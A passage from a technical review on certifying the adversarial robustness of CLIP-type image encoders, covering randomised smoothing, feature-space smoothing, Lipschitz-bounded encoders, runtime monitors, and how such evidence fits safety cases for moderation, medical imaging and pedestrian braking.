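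The yearly competition for verification tools shows what size of network researchers currently try to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list two vision transformers for which every pixel may change. These have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, less than a thousandth of CLIP's. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), one has two layers and the other has three, and they classify the 32 × 32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10 with about 60 percent accuracy. The competition allows pixel changes of up to 1/255. The networks' designers replaced layer normalisation, which CLIP uses, with a simpler operation.

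The competition does include larger networks. Some are image generators with up to 68 million parameters, a few of them with transformer layers, but only five input numbers vary. Another is a convolutional network with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, built from operations that are easier to bound than attention. Feasibility therefore depends on the number of free inputs and the type of operation as well as the parameter count.

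The same problem arises in language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops sound bounds for the attention heads of BERT-tiny, a very small text model. When the inputs could move by a distance of up to 0.002, the bounds for two first-layer heads were already too loose to tell the heads apart.

A proof usually assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding determines whether they count. Their rules allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, which is a fiftieth of the median margin Ren and colleagues measured for CLIP on CIFAR-100.

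The tools may improve quickly. Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the encoder as a black box and builds a new classifier around it. The new classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, labels each one with CLIP and returns the most frequent label. A small change to the picture can flip CLIP's label for one noisy copy, but it hardly changes the distribution of the copies, so it cannot change how often each label occurs by much.

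Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, restate the standard procedure, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019:

1. Choose a noise level σ. Make a small number of noisy copies of the picture by adding an independent normally distributed number, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. The most frequent label c is the candidate.
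2. Make n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many CLIP labels c.
3. From this count, calculate a number p such that, at the chosen confidence level, the true probability of label c on a noisy copy is at least p.
4. If p is not above ½, return no label. Otherwise return c with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The radius limits the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Step 2 uses fresh copies because a count on the copies used to select c would be biased towards c.

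The formula comes from a worst case. Suppose CLIP labels noisy copies c with probability p, and someone shifts the picture by a change of length r. The shift moves the whole cloud of copies by r. It does the most damage if CLIP says "c" exactly on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and the shift pushes the cloud towards the other side. The probability of c then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

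which stays above ½ as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other arrangement of CLIP's answers with the same p leaves c with at least this probability. The proof therefore needs no information about the encoder beyond p.

Take σ = 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and suppose that all 100,000 copies get the same label. At 99.9 percent confidence, the calculation is the one for a test set without errors:

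p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, so R ≈ 0.25 × 3.81 ≈ 0.95.

No vote can certify a larger radius with this noise level, sample size and confidence. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of length R can alter every value by R/√150,528, or about R/388. The table converts some radii into this change per value.

| Lower bound p | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Equal change to every pixel value |
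|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.04/255 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.21/255 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.38/255 |
| 0.99993 | 0.95 | 0.63/255 |

Even a unanimous vote therefore protects against a uniform change of only about 0.6 of a brightness step (1/255 of the full range). If the change is confined to part of the image, the same radius covers 4 steps in every colour value of a square of about 35 × 35 pixels, or 243 steps in one colour value of a single pixel.

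An attack that changes every value by 4/255 has a length of 6.1, more than six times the largest possible radius. To certify all changes of up to 2/255 per value, the user would need a radius of 3.04, which requires a σ of at least 0.8, close to the full range from black to white. Raising the number of unanimous copies from 100,000 to ten million only increases the radius from 0.95 to 1.21.

Fewer copies may be good enough for some uses. When 100 copies all agree, the largest radius is 0.375. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, found that 100 copies gave about half the average radius that 10,000 did. The chatbot they tested, LLaVA, answers in sentences instead of labels, so they used a second language model to sort each answer into "harmful" or "harmless" and certified the majority label. On four data-centre graphics processors, 100 copies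 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38.

### Open Vocabulary Certification

A user who rewords the prompts has to certify every picture again. Using 100,000 noisy copies of each picture on a consumer graphics card, Nirala and colleagues needed about 67 seconds per picture for CLIP-RN50, 35 seconds for ViT-B/32 and 146.5 seconds for ViT-B/16. At the CLIP-RN50 speed, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would take 39 days.

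The image encoder takes up nearly all of this time, and its output does not depend on the prompts. Nirala and colleagues therefore store the 100,000 noisy embeddings and, for a new prompt, compute only the inner products with the new text vectors. This method, which they call Open Vocabulary Certification, cuts the time for a new prompt from 67 to 1.44 seconds per picture and gives exactly the same radius as the full calculation. It requires 205 megabytes of storage per picture.

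The cached embeddings make it easy to try many prompts, but the user then has to correct for choosing among them. If someone tests 80 templates and keeps the one with the largest radius, the chance of a false certificate can rise from 0.1 to 8 percent. Dividing the permitted error among the 80 templates avoids this and lowers the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.25 only from 0.95 to 0.92.

Nirala and colleagues also tried to reuse a certificate from one prompt template for another. They compared the templates' text embeddings across all 1,000 ImageNet classes and looked at pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.98. Even for these pairs, the share of noisy copies that received the winning label often differed widely, so similar wording is no evidence of a similar radius. Comparing the predictions themselves on 10,000 noisy copies worked better. At σ = 0.25, about 30 percent of pictures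 had at least one known template whose predictions differed from the new one's on less than 1 percent of copies. The certificate could then carry over with a small deduction, but this saved only a modest amount of time on average.

A faster variant stores only the mean and covariance of the noisy embeddings, which takes 8.4 megabytes, and draws new embeddings from a normal distribution with those values. This is about three times as fast as reading the stored embeddings. But the real embeddings may not be normally distributed, and the method sometimes gave a larger radius than the full calculation. This no longer happened in Nirala and colleagues' experiments after they lowered the estimated probability by 1 percent. Without a bound on the approximation error, however, the result is an estimate rather than a proof.

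The certified radius also depends on how pixel values are scaled. CLIP's standard preprocessing subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a number between 0.26 and 0.28. Nirala and colleagues add the noise after this step, so a radius of 0.95 in the rescaled picture guarantees a radius of only about 0.25 on the original scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.17/255. When they certified CLIP-RN50 on the original scale, they found its robustness "quite limited". On that scale, the same σ is nearly four times as strong relative to the picture, and CLIP's training did not prepare it for noisy pictures.

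For CIFAR-10, the certified radius must also be divided by seven to apply to the original picture. CLIP enlarges these pictures from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels, so each original pixel covers about 49 enlarged ones, and the Euclidean length of a change to the original grows roughly seven times.

### Feature-Space Smoothing

A certified vote protects one list of classes. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the embedding itself, so that the same guarantee can serve several tasks. Their smoothed encoder returns the average embedding of the noisy copies,

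f̂(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ],

where f(x) is the ordinary embedding. To measure how well the encoder tolerates noise, they define a robustness score between 0 and 1:

S = ½ (1 + average cosine between f(x + noise) and f(x)).

For every changed picture x' within a distance ε of x, they prove that

cos( f̂(x'), f(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) > ε/σ.

The proof extends the argument about votes. Instead of a yes-or-no vote, each noisy copy contributes a number between 0 and 1, equal to ½(1 + its cosine with f(x)). If the average of these numbers is S, moving the picture by ε can lower it to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ), and the worst case is again a flat boundary. Averaging is linear, so the new average equals ½(1 + ⟨f̂(x'), f(x)⟩), which gives the bound for the inner product. The vector f̂(x') is at most one unit long, so dividing by its length to get the cosine cannot lower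 a positive inner product.

Suppose the noisy embeddings have an average cosine of 0.90 with the original, so S = 0.95, and let σ = 0.5. For a change of length 0.25, the cosine is guaranteed to stay above Φ(1.645 − 0.5) × 2 − 1 ≈ 0.75. For a change of length 0.5, the guarantee drops to 0.48.

Xia and colleagues use a cosine of 0.5 as their threshold for a protected embedding. This is a weak requirement because it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while two ImageNet photographs of the same class are typically 46 degrees apart. An embedding that passes could therefore still belong to a different class.

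To certify the label, they calculate how close a vector on the decision boundary can come to f(x). For the boundary between classes c and c', the largest possible cosine is √(1 − d²), where d is the distance from f(x) to that boundary, as in the truck example. The label holds if the guaranteed cosine exceeds this value for every rival. With d as the distance to the nearest boundary, the certified radius is

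R = σ [ Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹( ½(1 + √(1 − d²)) ) ].

This is demanding for a zero-shot classifier because its boundaries are close. With d = 0.063, the radius is positive only if the noisy embeddings have an average cosine above 0.998 with the original.

Ordinary encoders are much less stable than that, so Xia and colleagues add two trained parts and leave the encoder unchanged. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans each noisy copy before it enters the encoder, and a smaller network corrects the embedding afterwards. At σ = 0.5, these parts raised the average radius within which the cosine stays above 0.5 from 0.10 to 0.46 for CLIP ViT-L/14, from 0.13 to 0.51 for SigLIP 2, and from 0.01 to 0.36 for EVA-CLIP, another CLIP-type model. The proof does not depend on how well the denoiser works, because a bad denoiser produces a low score S and therefore a small radius.

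The next table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy is the percentage of pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. "Embedding" is the new method, and "vote" is ordinary randomised smoothing with the same denoiser.

| Encoder | Certificate | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
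| CLIP | Embedding | 86.7 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| CLIP | Vote | 86.8 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 63.2 | 53.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Embedding | 91.3 | 85.6 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 64.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Vote | 91.3 | 86.2 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 67.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | Embedding | 86.4 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 57.3 |
| EVA-CLIP | Vote | 86.4 | 76.6 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 54.5 |

The two methods perform about equally well, so the main advantage of certifying the embedding is that it can be reused. The trained parts matter more than the choice between the methods. Without them, CLIP's certified accuracy with the embedding method was 45.3 percent at a radius of 0.25 and 6.6 percent at 1.00.

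These figures do not describe zero-shot classification on the full ImageNet task. Xia and colleagues used only 50 of the 1,000 classes and trained a small classifier on the embeddings. This classifier creates much wider margins than text prompts do. The denoiser also learned from photographs of the same 50 classes, so it might work less well on drawings or night scenes, which would lower the certified accuracy.

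A search with full access to the defended model left CLIP's accuracy at about 87 percent for changes of length 1, so the true worst-case accuracy lies between 50 and 87 percent. The 87 percent figure is probably too high, because the search tried to lower the similarity between the embeddings rather than change the label. At length 16, the strongest version of the search pushed the cosine similarity below 0.5 for 99.4 percent of pictures, but 86 percent still received the right label.

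Xia and colleagues tested a zero-shot task on COCO, in which the model must pick the right caption for a photograph from a large set. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which the model ranked the right caption first with at least the stated radius. They give no COCO results for EVA-CLIP. Without smoothing, CLIP picked the right caption for 56.1 percent of photographs and SigLIP 2 for 67.7 percent.

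| Encoder | σ | Radius 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.125 | 51.9 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | 0.25 | 45.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| CLIP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.125 | 65.4 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 20.6 | 16.3 | 16.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.50 | 43.9 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.1 |

More than half of the correct answers are no longer certified at a radius of 0.125, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.08/255. Xia and colleagues attribute this to similar captions, which leave only narrow margins.

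Even these low figures may be too high. One example is the 9.3 percent for CLIP at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.50. CLIP's image-text cosines are about 0.3, which keeps the distance d to the nearest boundary below roughly 0.3. By the formula for R, the noisy embeddings of the photographs in that 9.3 percent would therefore need an average cosine above 0.9999 with the original. In the ImageNet experiment with the same encoder and noise level, almost no photograph reached 0.993.

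Xia and colleagues estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies and state no confidence bound for it, though they do use one for the vote. Even if all 10,000 copies had a perfect cosine of 1, a method that assumes only that the scores lie between 0 and 1 could guarantee only S ≥ 0.9993 at 99.9 percent confidence, while a radius of 0.50 needs about 0.99997. The larger COCO radii are therefore estimates, and a certificate would have to use the lower confidence bound on S.

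### Encoders with a built-in limit

Some researchers design the network to limit how far its output can move when the picture changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of length r to the picture never moves the output by more than Lr. If the output must move at least d before the label can change, the label stays the same for every change to the picture shorter than d/L. Computing this certificate takes one pass through the network and needs no random sampling, and the certificate covers the network that the user runs.

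*LipShiFT* (2025) presents a vision transformer built for this purpose, with a tight bound on L. The method cannot certify an existing CLIP model, because it requires training a new image encoder of this design together with a text encoder. A small L also makes it harder for the encoder to give different pictures clearly different embeddings. For a boundary at a distance of 0.063, a radius of 0.95 would require an L of about 0.07.

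Smoothing an embedding also limits L. The bound in Xia and colleagues' proof implies that a change of length r moves the smoothed embedding by at most 0.8r/σ, so L is at most 1.6 for σ = 0.5. If the smoothed embedding is 0.063 from the nearest boundary, the label is safe for changes of length up to 0.063/1.6 ≈ 0.04. This method only requires the average of the noisy embeddings to stay clear of the boundary, even if individual ones are far from the original embedding. It can therefore certify predictions with narrow zero-shot margins when the cosine bound gives no guarantee. But the radius is tiny, and a vote among the noisy copies does better whenever most of them agree on the label.

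### What a pixel certificate covers

The guarantee from randomised smoothing covers only the smoothed classifier, so a user who certifies a picture with 100,000 noisy copies and then runs plain CLIP has no guarantee for that answer. Running the smoothed classifier means passing many noisy copies of every picture through the encoder and deciding what to do when the vote is too close to return a label. The confidence level applies to each picture separately, so at 99.9 percent, up to about 1,000 of every million certificates could be false.

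Natural changes are far longer than any of these radii. Darkening a picture by ten brightness steps gives a change of length 15, which is 16 times the largest radius at σ = 0.25. Fog that alters a typical pixel value by 50 steps gives a length of 76, or 80 times that radius. Raising σ enough to cover such changes would hide the picture in noise. Smoothing can certify larger natural changes only if the noise acts on a few numbers that describe the change. Such changes include the colour shifts that Kumar and colleagues treat and the geometric transformations that Seferis and colleagues mention, but fog and dusk can't be described in so few numbers.

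A user can certify the prediction for a photograph taken in fog, but a large radius shows only that pixel changes within it won't change the label, which may be wrong.

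## Using the evidence in safety-relevant classification

How much certainty a user needs depends on the consequence of a wrong label, which might be a wrongly deleted upload, a missed diagnosis or a car that fails to brake.

### Where contrastive models take part in safety decisions

Online services use CLIP-type models to filter images. *T2ISafety* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, notes that CLIP-based safety classifiers are widely used but often misread the context and miss some harmful images. Newer filters use larger multimodal models. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reports that one such model found about 90 percent of the prohibited images in two categories of its developers' synthetic test set, and that 88 to 96 percent of the images it flagged were prohibited. The second figure depends on how common prohibited images are, so it would not apply to a real service. If one upload in 10,000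 were prohibited, and a filter found 90 percent of these but also flagged 1 percent of harmless uploads, reviewers would see about 110 harmless images for each prohibited one.

A filter can also be one of several checks. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes how the platform added an open-source image-understanding model to its system for detecting copies of known illegal images. Staff review every match that is not an exact copy.

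In driving, CLIP can help to test another model by labelling the test pictures. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a pedestrian detector misses children more often than adults needs to know which pictures show children. In *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to label such attributes. On 19,090 pictures of simulated pedestrians, CLIP recognised 79 percent of the children but 53 percent of the adults.

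Labels this inaccurate can hide the weakness the developer is looking for. Suppose the detector misses 20 percent of children and 5 percent of adults, regardless of how CLIP labels them. Two-thirds of the pedestrians that CLIP labels "child" are adults, so the measured miss rate for that group is only about 10 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the "adult" group. CLIP labelled gender more accurately, getting about 90 percent right on some 120 real street and railway pictures. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that people need to check the labels.

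CheXzero is a contrastive image-text model that detects diseases in chest X-rays from written prompts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared it with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. For each of three findings, the model scored an X-ray with the finding higher than one without it about 92 to 94 percent of the time, which was comparable to or better than the radiologists. But its miss rates differed more between groups of patients than the radiologists' did. On a Spanish collection of 39,053 X-rays, its miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and by 24.1 points for multiple nodules.

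Yang, Liu and colleagues also found that the groups in which CheXzero missed more disease had fewer false alarms. This suggests that the model's scores are lower for some groups, so a single threshold affects them differently. A hospital could check for this by measuring both error rates in each group of its own patients.

### What a safety case requires

A developer who wants to rely on such a model needs a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), developed at the University of York, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. AMLAS has six stages, in which the developer defines the model's role in the system, sets its safety requirements, justifies the data, justifies the training, verifies the model and tests it inside the complete system.

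A downloaded CLIP model fits the AMLAS process badly because the user did not collect the training data or train the model, and so has little evidence for those stages. AMLAS also requires verification data that had no influence on training, so the test images should be newer than CLIP's training data.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (SOTIF) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but perceives its surroundings badly. It excludes deliberate attacks, as Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) note in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, so evidence about them belongs in a separate security argument. Aviation rules are less settled. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and an EASA conference paper (2026) still calls them a proposed amendment.

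Each kind of evidence supports or defeats a different claim in a safety case.

| Evidence | Claim it supports or defeats | Premise still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Supports: the error rate in the tested conditions is below a stated limit | The pictures in use come from the same conditions |
| Counterexample that is a real image | Defeats: the classifier labels every picture in the region correctly | To show a danger: such pictures occur in use, or someone would make them |
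| Counterexample that is only a vector | Defeats: the specification holds for the whole region of vectors | Some picture produces this vector |
| Failed search | Supports: this search finds no counterexample with this much computation | No better search would find one |
| Pixel certificate | Supports: the smoothed classifier's label stays the same within the radius | The label is right, and changes in use stay within the radius |
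| Path certificate | Supports: the label stays the same along a curve of embeddings | The label is right, and real pictures of the change stay close to the curve |

Some of these kinds of evidence can be combined. A test set with known labels measures how often the certified label is right, which is one of the things a pixel certificate does not establish. A path certificate can help a tester choose what to photograph, starting with the pictures whose labels change soonest along the curve. Those photographs are not a random sample, so the tester has to leave them out of the error-rate estimate.

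A real counterexample disproves a claim about every picture, but it does not necessarily disprove a claim about an error rate. For example, a classifier can miss some pedestrians and still meet a requirement to miss at most 7 percent of them.

### A pedestrian detector as a second check

Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build a complete safety case for SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, an object detector called YOLOv5 uses the camera image to classify whether the object is a pedestrian. The car brakes only if YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian and two further checks find nothing implausible. Suppose a developer replaced YOLOv5 with CLIP, which would classify the part of the image where the radar found the object.

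The table lists three of SMIRK's requirements for the camera model and how much test evidence would establish each at 95 percent confidence, calculated with the test-set formula.

| Requirement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres | 42 independent pedestrians without a miss, or 300 with at most 13 misses |
| At most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres | About 3,000 independent images without a false detection |
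| In 99 percent of five-image sequences, misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once | 299 independent sequences that all meet the condition |

The limit on missed pedestrians is looser than the limit on false detections. This makes sense for a driver-assistance system, because the driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but cannot counteract sudden unnecessary braking. A vehicle without a driver would need a much lower miss rate.

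The requirement that at most 1 percent of sequences contain two or more misses is stricter than the 7 percent limit for individual images. If a model missed pedestrians in 7 percent of images and these misses were independent, about 4 percent of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses. To meet the sequence requirement, the miss rate per image would have to fall to about 3.3 percent. If the model tends to miss the same pedestrian in all five images or in none, the rate would have to be at most 1 percent.

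False detections add up in a similar way. At ten images per second, the camera model examines an object up to 40 times in four seconds. If it makes one false detection per 1,000 images and the errors are independent, it would mistake about 4 percent of harmless objects for a pedestrian at least once. The further checks therefore have to stop most of these errors from triggering the brakes.

All these numbers are valid only if the tests are independent. SMIRK's final test data came from 1,848 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, but these showed only three different human figures. If clothing or body shape causes the misses, the data are closer to three independent tests than to 1,848.

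Borg and colleagues also limited the operating conditions to clear daylight, a rural road, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Adding dusk and rain would give four combinations of light and weather. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 7 percent in all four, the developer would need 61 pedestrians without a miss in each combination, or 244 in total. Dusk could be a particular problem for CLIP. Hu and colleagues mention in passing that the version they used was only 14.8 percent accurate under changes in brightness.

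How the system combines its sensors matters as much as the miss rate. In SMIRK, the radar and the camera model must agree before the system brakes, so it fails to brake for every pedestrian the camera model misses. If either sensor alone could trigger the brakes, the system would miss only the pedestrians that both sensors miss, but it would brake unnecessarily more often. With miss rates of 1 percent for the radar and 7 percent for CLIP, it would miss 0.07 percent of pedestrians if the failures were independent, and 1 percent if CLIP also missed every pedestrian the radar missed. Showing directly that the joint rate is below 0.07 percent would take a test on about 4,300 pedestrians with no joint misses.

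### Runtime monitoring and abstention

A runtime monitor checks each answer while the system is in use and can reject it. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes a tool for aerospace, SemaLens, that uses a CLIP-type model to check camera images against written requirements during operation. Hu and colleagues tested a related monitor on the RIVAL10 photographs. It watches the same ResNet18 classifier that Mangal and colleagues analysed with linear programming, and works as follows:

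1. Translate the classifier's embedding of the picture into CLIP's space with the fitted linear map.
2. For every pair of the 18 concepts, record whether the first is stronger than the second. The resulting grid of 324 yes-or-no answers is the picture's heatmap.
3. In advance, make two reference heatmaps for each class, one from correctly classified pictures and one from misclassified or attacked pictures. Each reference marks the orderings that held for at least 60 percent of its pictures.
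4. Compare the new picture's heatmap with both references for the predicted class. Flag the picture if it overlaps more with the reference for errors.

The attacks in the table all used a limit of 8/255. FAB and FGSM are two other gradient attacks.

| Type of error | Bad pictures flagged | Good pictures passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB attack | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM attack | 74.0% | 94.3% |
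| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Misclassification without an attack | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80 percent for both attacks and ordinary misclassifications, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 16.3 percent. The rates for single classes lie between 50 and 100 percent and cannot average to 16.3 percent, so the overall rate was probably calculated differently. The class rates are based on about 41 misclassified pictures in total, or about four per class.

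The difference greatly affects how many errors get past the monitor. ResNet18 misclassifies about 327 of every 10,000 test photographs. At the rates in the last row, the monitor would flag 53 of these errors along with 474 correct answers, reducing the error rate only from 3.3 percent overall to 2.9 percent among the unflagged answers. If it caught 80 percent of the errors with the same number of false alarms, the error rate among unflagged answers would be 0.7 percent.

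CLIP's own label would have been a better monitor on these photographs. ResNet18 misclassified 163 of them, and CLIP labelled 145 of those correctly, so flagging every disagreement would have caught at least 89 percent of the errors. CLIP's overall accuracy was 98.79 percent, so false alarms would have affected about 1 percent of ResNet18's correct answers. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too demanding to run alongside the classifier, whereas their monitor needs only the linear map and the stored heatmaps.

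Even so, the two models do not fail independently. CLIP was wrong on 11 percent of the photographs that ResNet18 misclassified, about nine times its overall error rate. Multiplying the two error rates would therefore make the combination look much safer than it is. The attacks in the table also targeted the classifier, not the monitor.

The system's purpose should determine what happens to a flagged picture. A moderation service can send it to a reviewer, and a hospital can send it to a radiologist. Both could also refer pictures for which conformal prediction returns many labels. A braking system has no time for human review, so it must either brake or not brake when it rejects a picture. SMIRK does not brake, which leaves the decision to the driver.

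### A small verified module behind the encoder

Some designs avoid having to trust the image encoder. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's controller into two networks. The large one condenses the camera picture and the instruction into a context embedding, a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small one, which has two layers of 32 units, chooses the robot's action based on the context embedding and the readings of simple safety sensors, such as laser distance measurements.

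The specification concerns only the small network. For a set R of dangerous sensor readings, it requires that

for every s in R and every z in [−1, 1]^d, the chosen action is safe,

where s stands for the readings and z for the context embedding with d entries. For example, when the laser measures an obstacle close ahead, the network must not choose "forward", whatever the large network has made of the picture. A wrong perception therefore cannot invalidate the guarantee. Unreachable embeddings also stop being a problem, because the requirement covers all of them and does not depend on what the picture shows.

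The small network does not satisfy the specification everywhere. The verifier divides the network's input space into boxes and finds those where the action is always safe. Outside these boxes, a program called a shield checks each action during operation and replaces unsafe ones. The table shows the results in simulation. SmolVLA is an existing model that controls robots from pictures and instructions.

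| Task | Certified share of input space | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

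The verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes and only has to run once. The shield reduced performance slightly except with SmolVLA, where it replaced about one action in 90 and the success rate fell by 12 percentage points.

The certificate is a statistical guarantee that, with 99.99 percent confidence, at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume contains unsafe actions. This limits the unsafe share of the input space rather than the share of time the robot acts unsafely. In the indoor task with the custom model, the certified volume is 78.9 percent of the input space, so the unsafe part could be as large as 0.39 percent of the input space. If the robot spent its time evenly across a region that makes up 1 percent of the input space, and that region contained all of the unsafe part, the robot could act unsafely 39 percent of the time without contradicting the certificate. In the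 experiments, the robot acted unsafely far less often.

Corsi and colleagues also ran the indoor system on a real robot for 18 episodes. The robot had no collisions when the shield was on, but collided in 27.8 percent of episodes when it was off. It reached its goal in 61.1 percent of episodes both with and without the shield. Eighteen episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15 percent, so most of the assurance has to come from the verification and the shield.

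That assurance depends on accurate sensor readings, and Corsi and colleagues state that the safety sensors must be properly calibrated. If a laser beam passes through a glass door, the network can satisfy its specification while the robot drives into the door. The design requires evidence about the laser rather than the camera, which is a real gain because eleven distances are much easier to test than 150,528 pixel values. But it cannot enforce requirements that depend on recognising objects, such as not placing a glass cup near the edge of a table. In the pedestrian example, a small verified module could make the car brake for every nearby object, but it would need the camera to tell pedestrians from other objects.

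Another approach includes the camera in the proof by modelling the images it would produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a small network to generate the image a camera would take from a given position, under a given range of conditions such as lighting. A verifier then analyses this network together with the controller. On a colour version of an emergency-braking benchmark, the verifier proved safety or found a failure for over 80 percent of the possible starting states. The result applies to the real system only to the extent that the generated images resemble real ones. The method also avoids layer normalisation, which verifiers bound loosely, so a CLIP encoder would be a difficult controller to analyse.

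### Can CLIP be the only safeguard?

One view is that known counterexamples rule out relying on this evidence in safety-relevant classification. Unmodified CLIP has a counterexample within 2/255 of nearly every picture, and anyone with a copy of the model can search for one. Corsi and colleagues argue that even without attackers, testing cannot practically establish 99.999 percent reliability, and failures can still occur outside the tested conditions. By the test-set formula, showing this level of reliability would take about 300,000 independent tests without an error.

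The opposing view is that a low measured error rate can be enough if a monitor or a person catches some of the remaining errors. SOTIF requires the absence of unreasonable risk, which is weaker than requiring the absence of errors. Radiologists miss diseases too, so a hospital would compare error rates instead of asking for a proof. And a counterexample that a program made by adjusting thousands of pixel values may never appear in a roadside camera's images.

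For image moderation, the first view is more convincing, because the person who uploads a picture controls every pixel and may want to evade the filter. Human review of flagged pictures does not help if the altered picture is never flagged. Retraining the encoder makes evasion harder. In an experiment from *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), a retrained CLIP still detected most unsafe pictures under attack and lost only about one percentage point on unaltered ones. But the experiment tested only the attacks its search found, so a stronger attack could do better. A service therefore needs at least one safeguard that does not use the same encoder, such as user reports.

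If nobody is trying to deceive the camera, measured error rates can support the use of CLIP, provided the tests cover the real conditions and the required error rate is high enough to measure. A maximum miss rate of 7 percent for a driver-assistance system is high enough, but a limit of one failure in 100,000 is too low. In that case, it is better to design the system so that a wrong label cannot cause an accident by itself.
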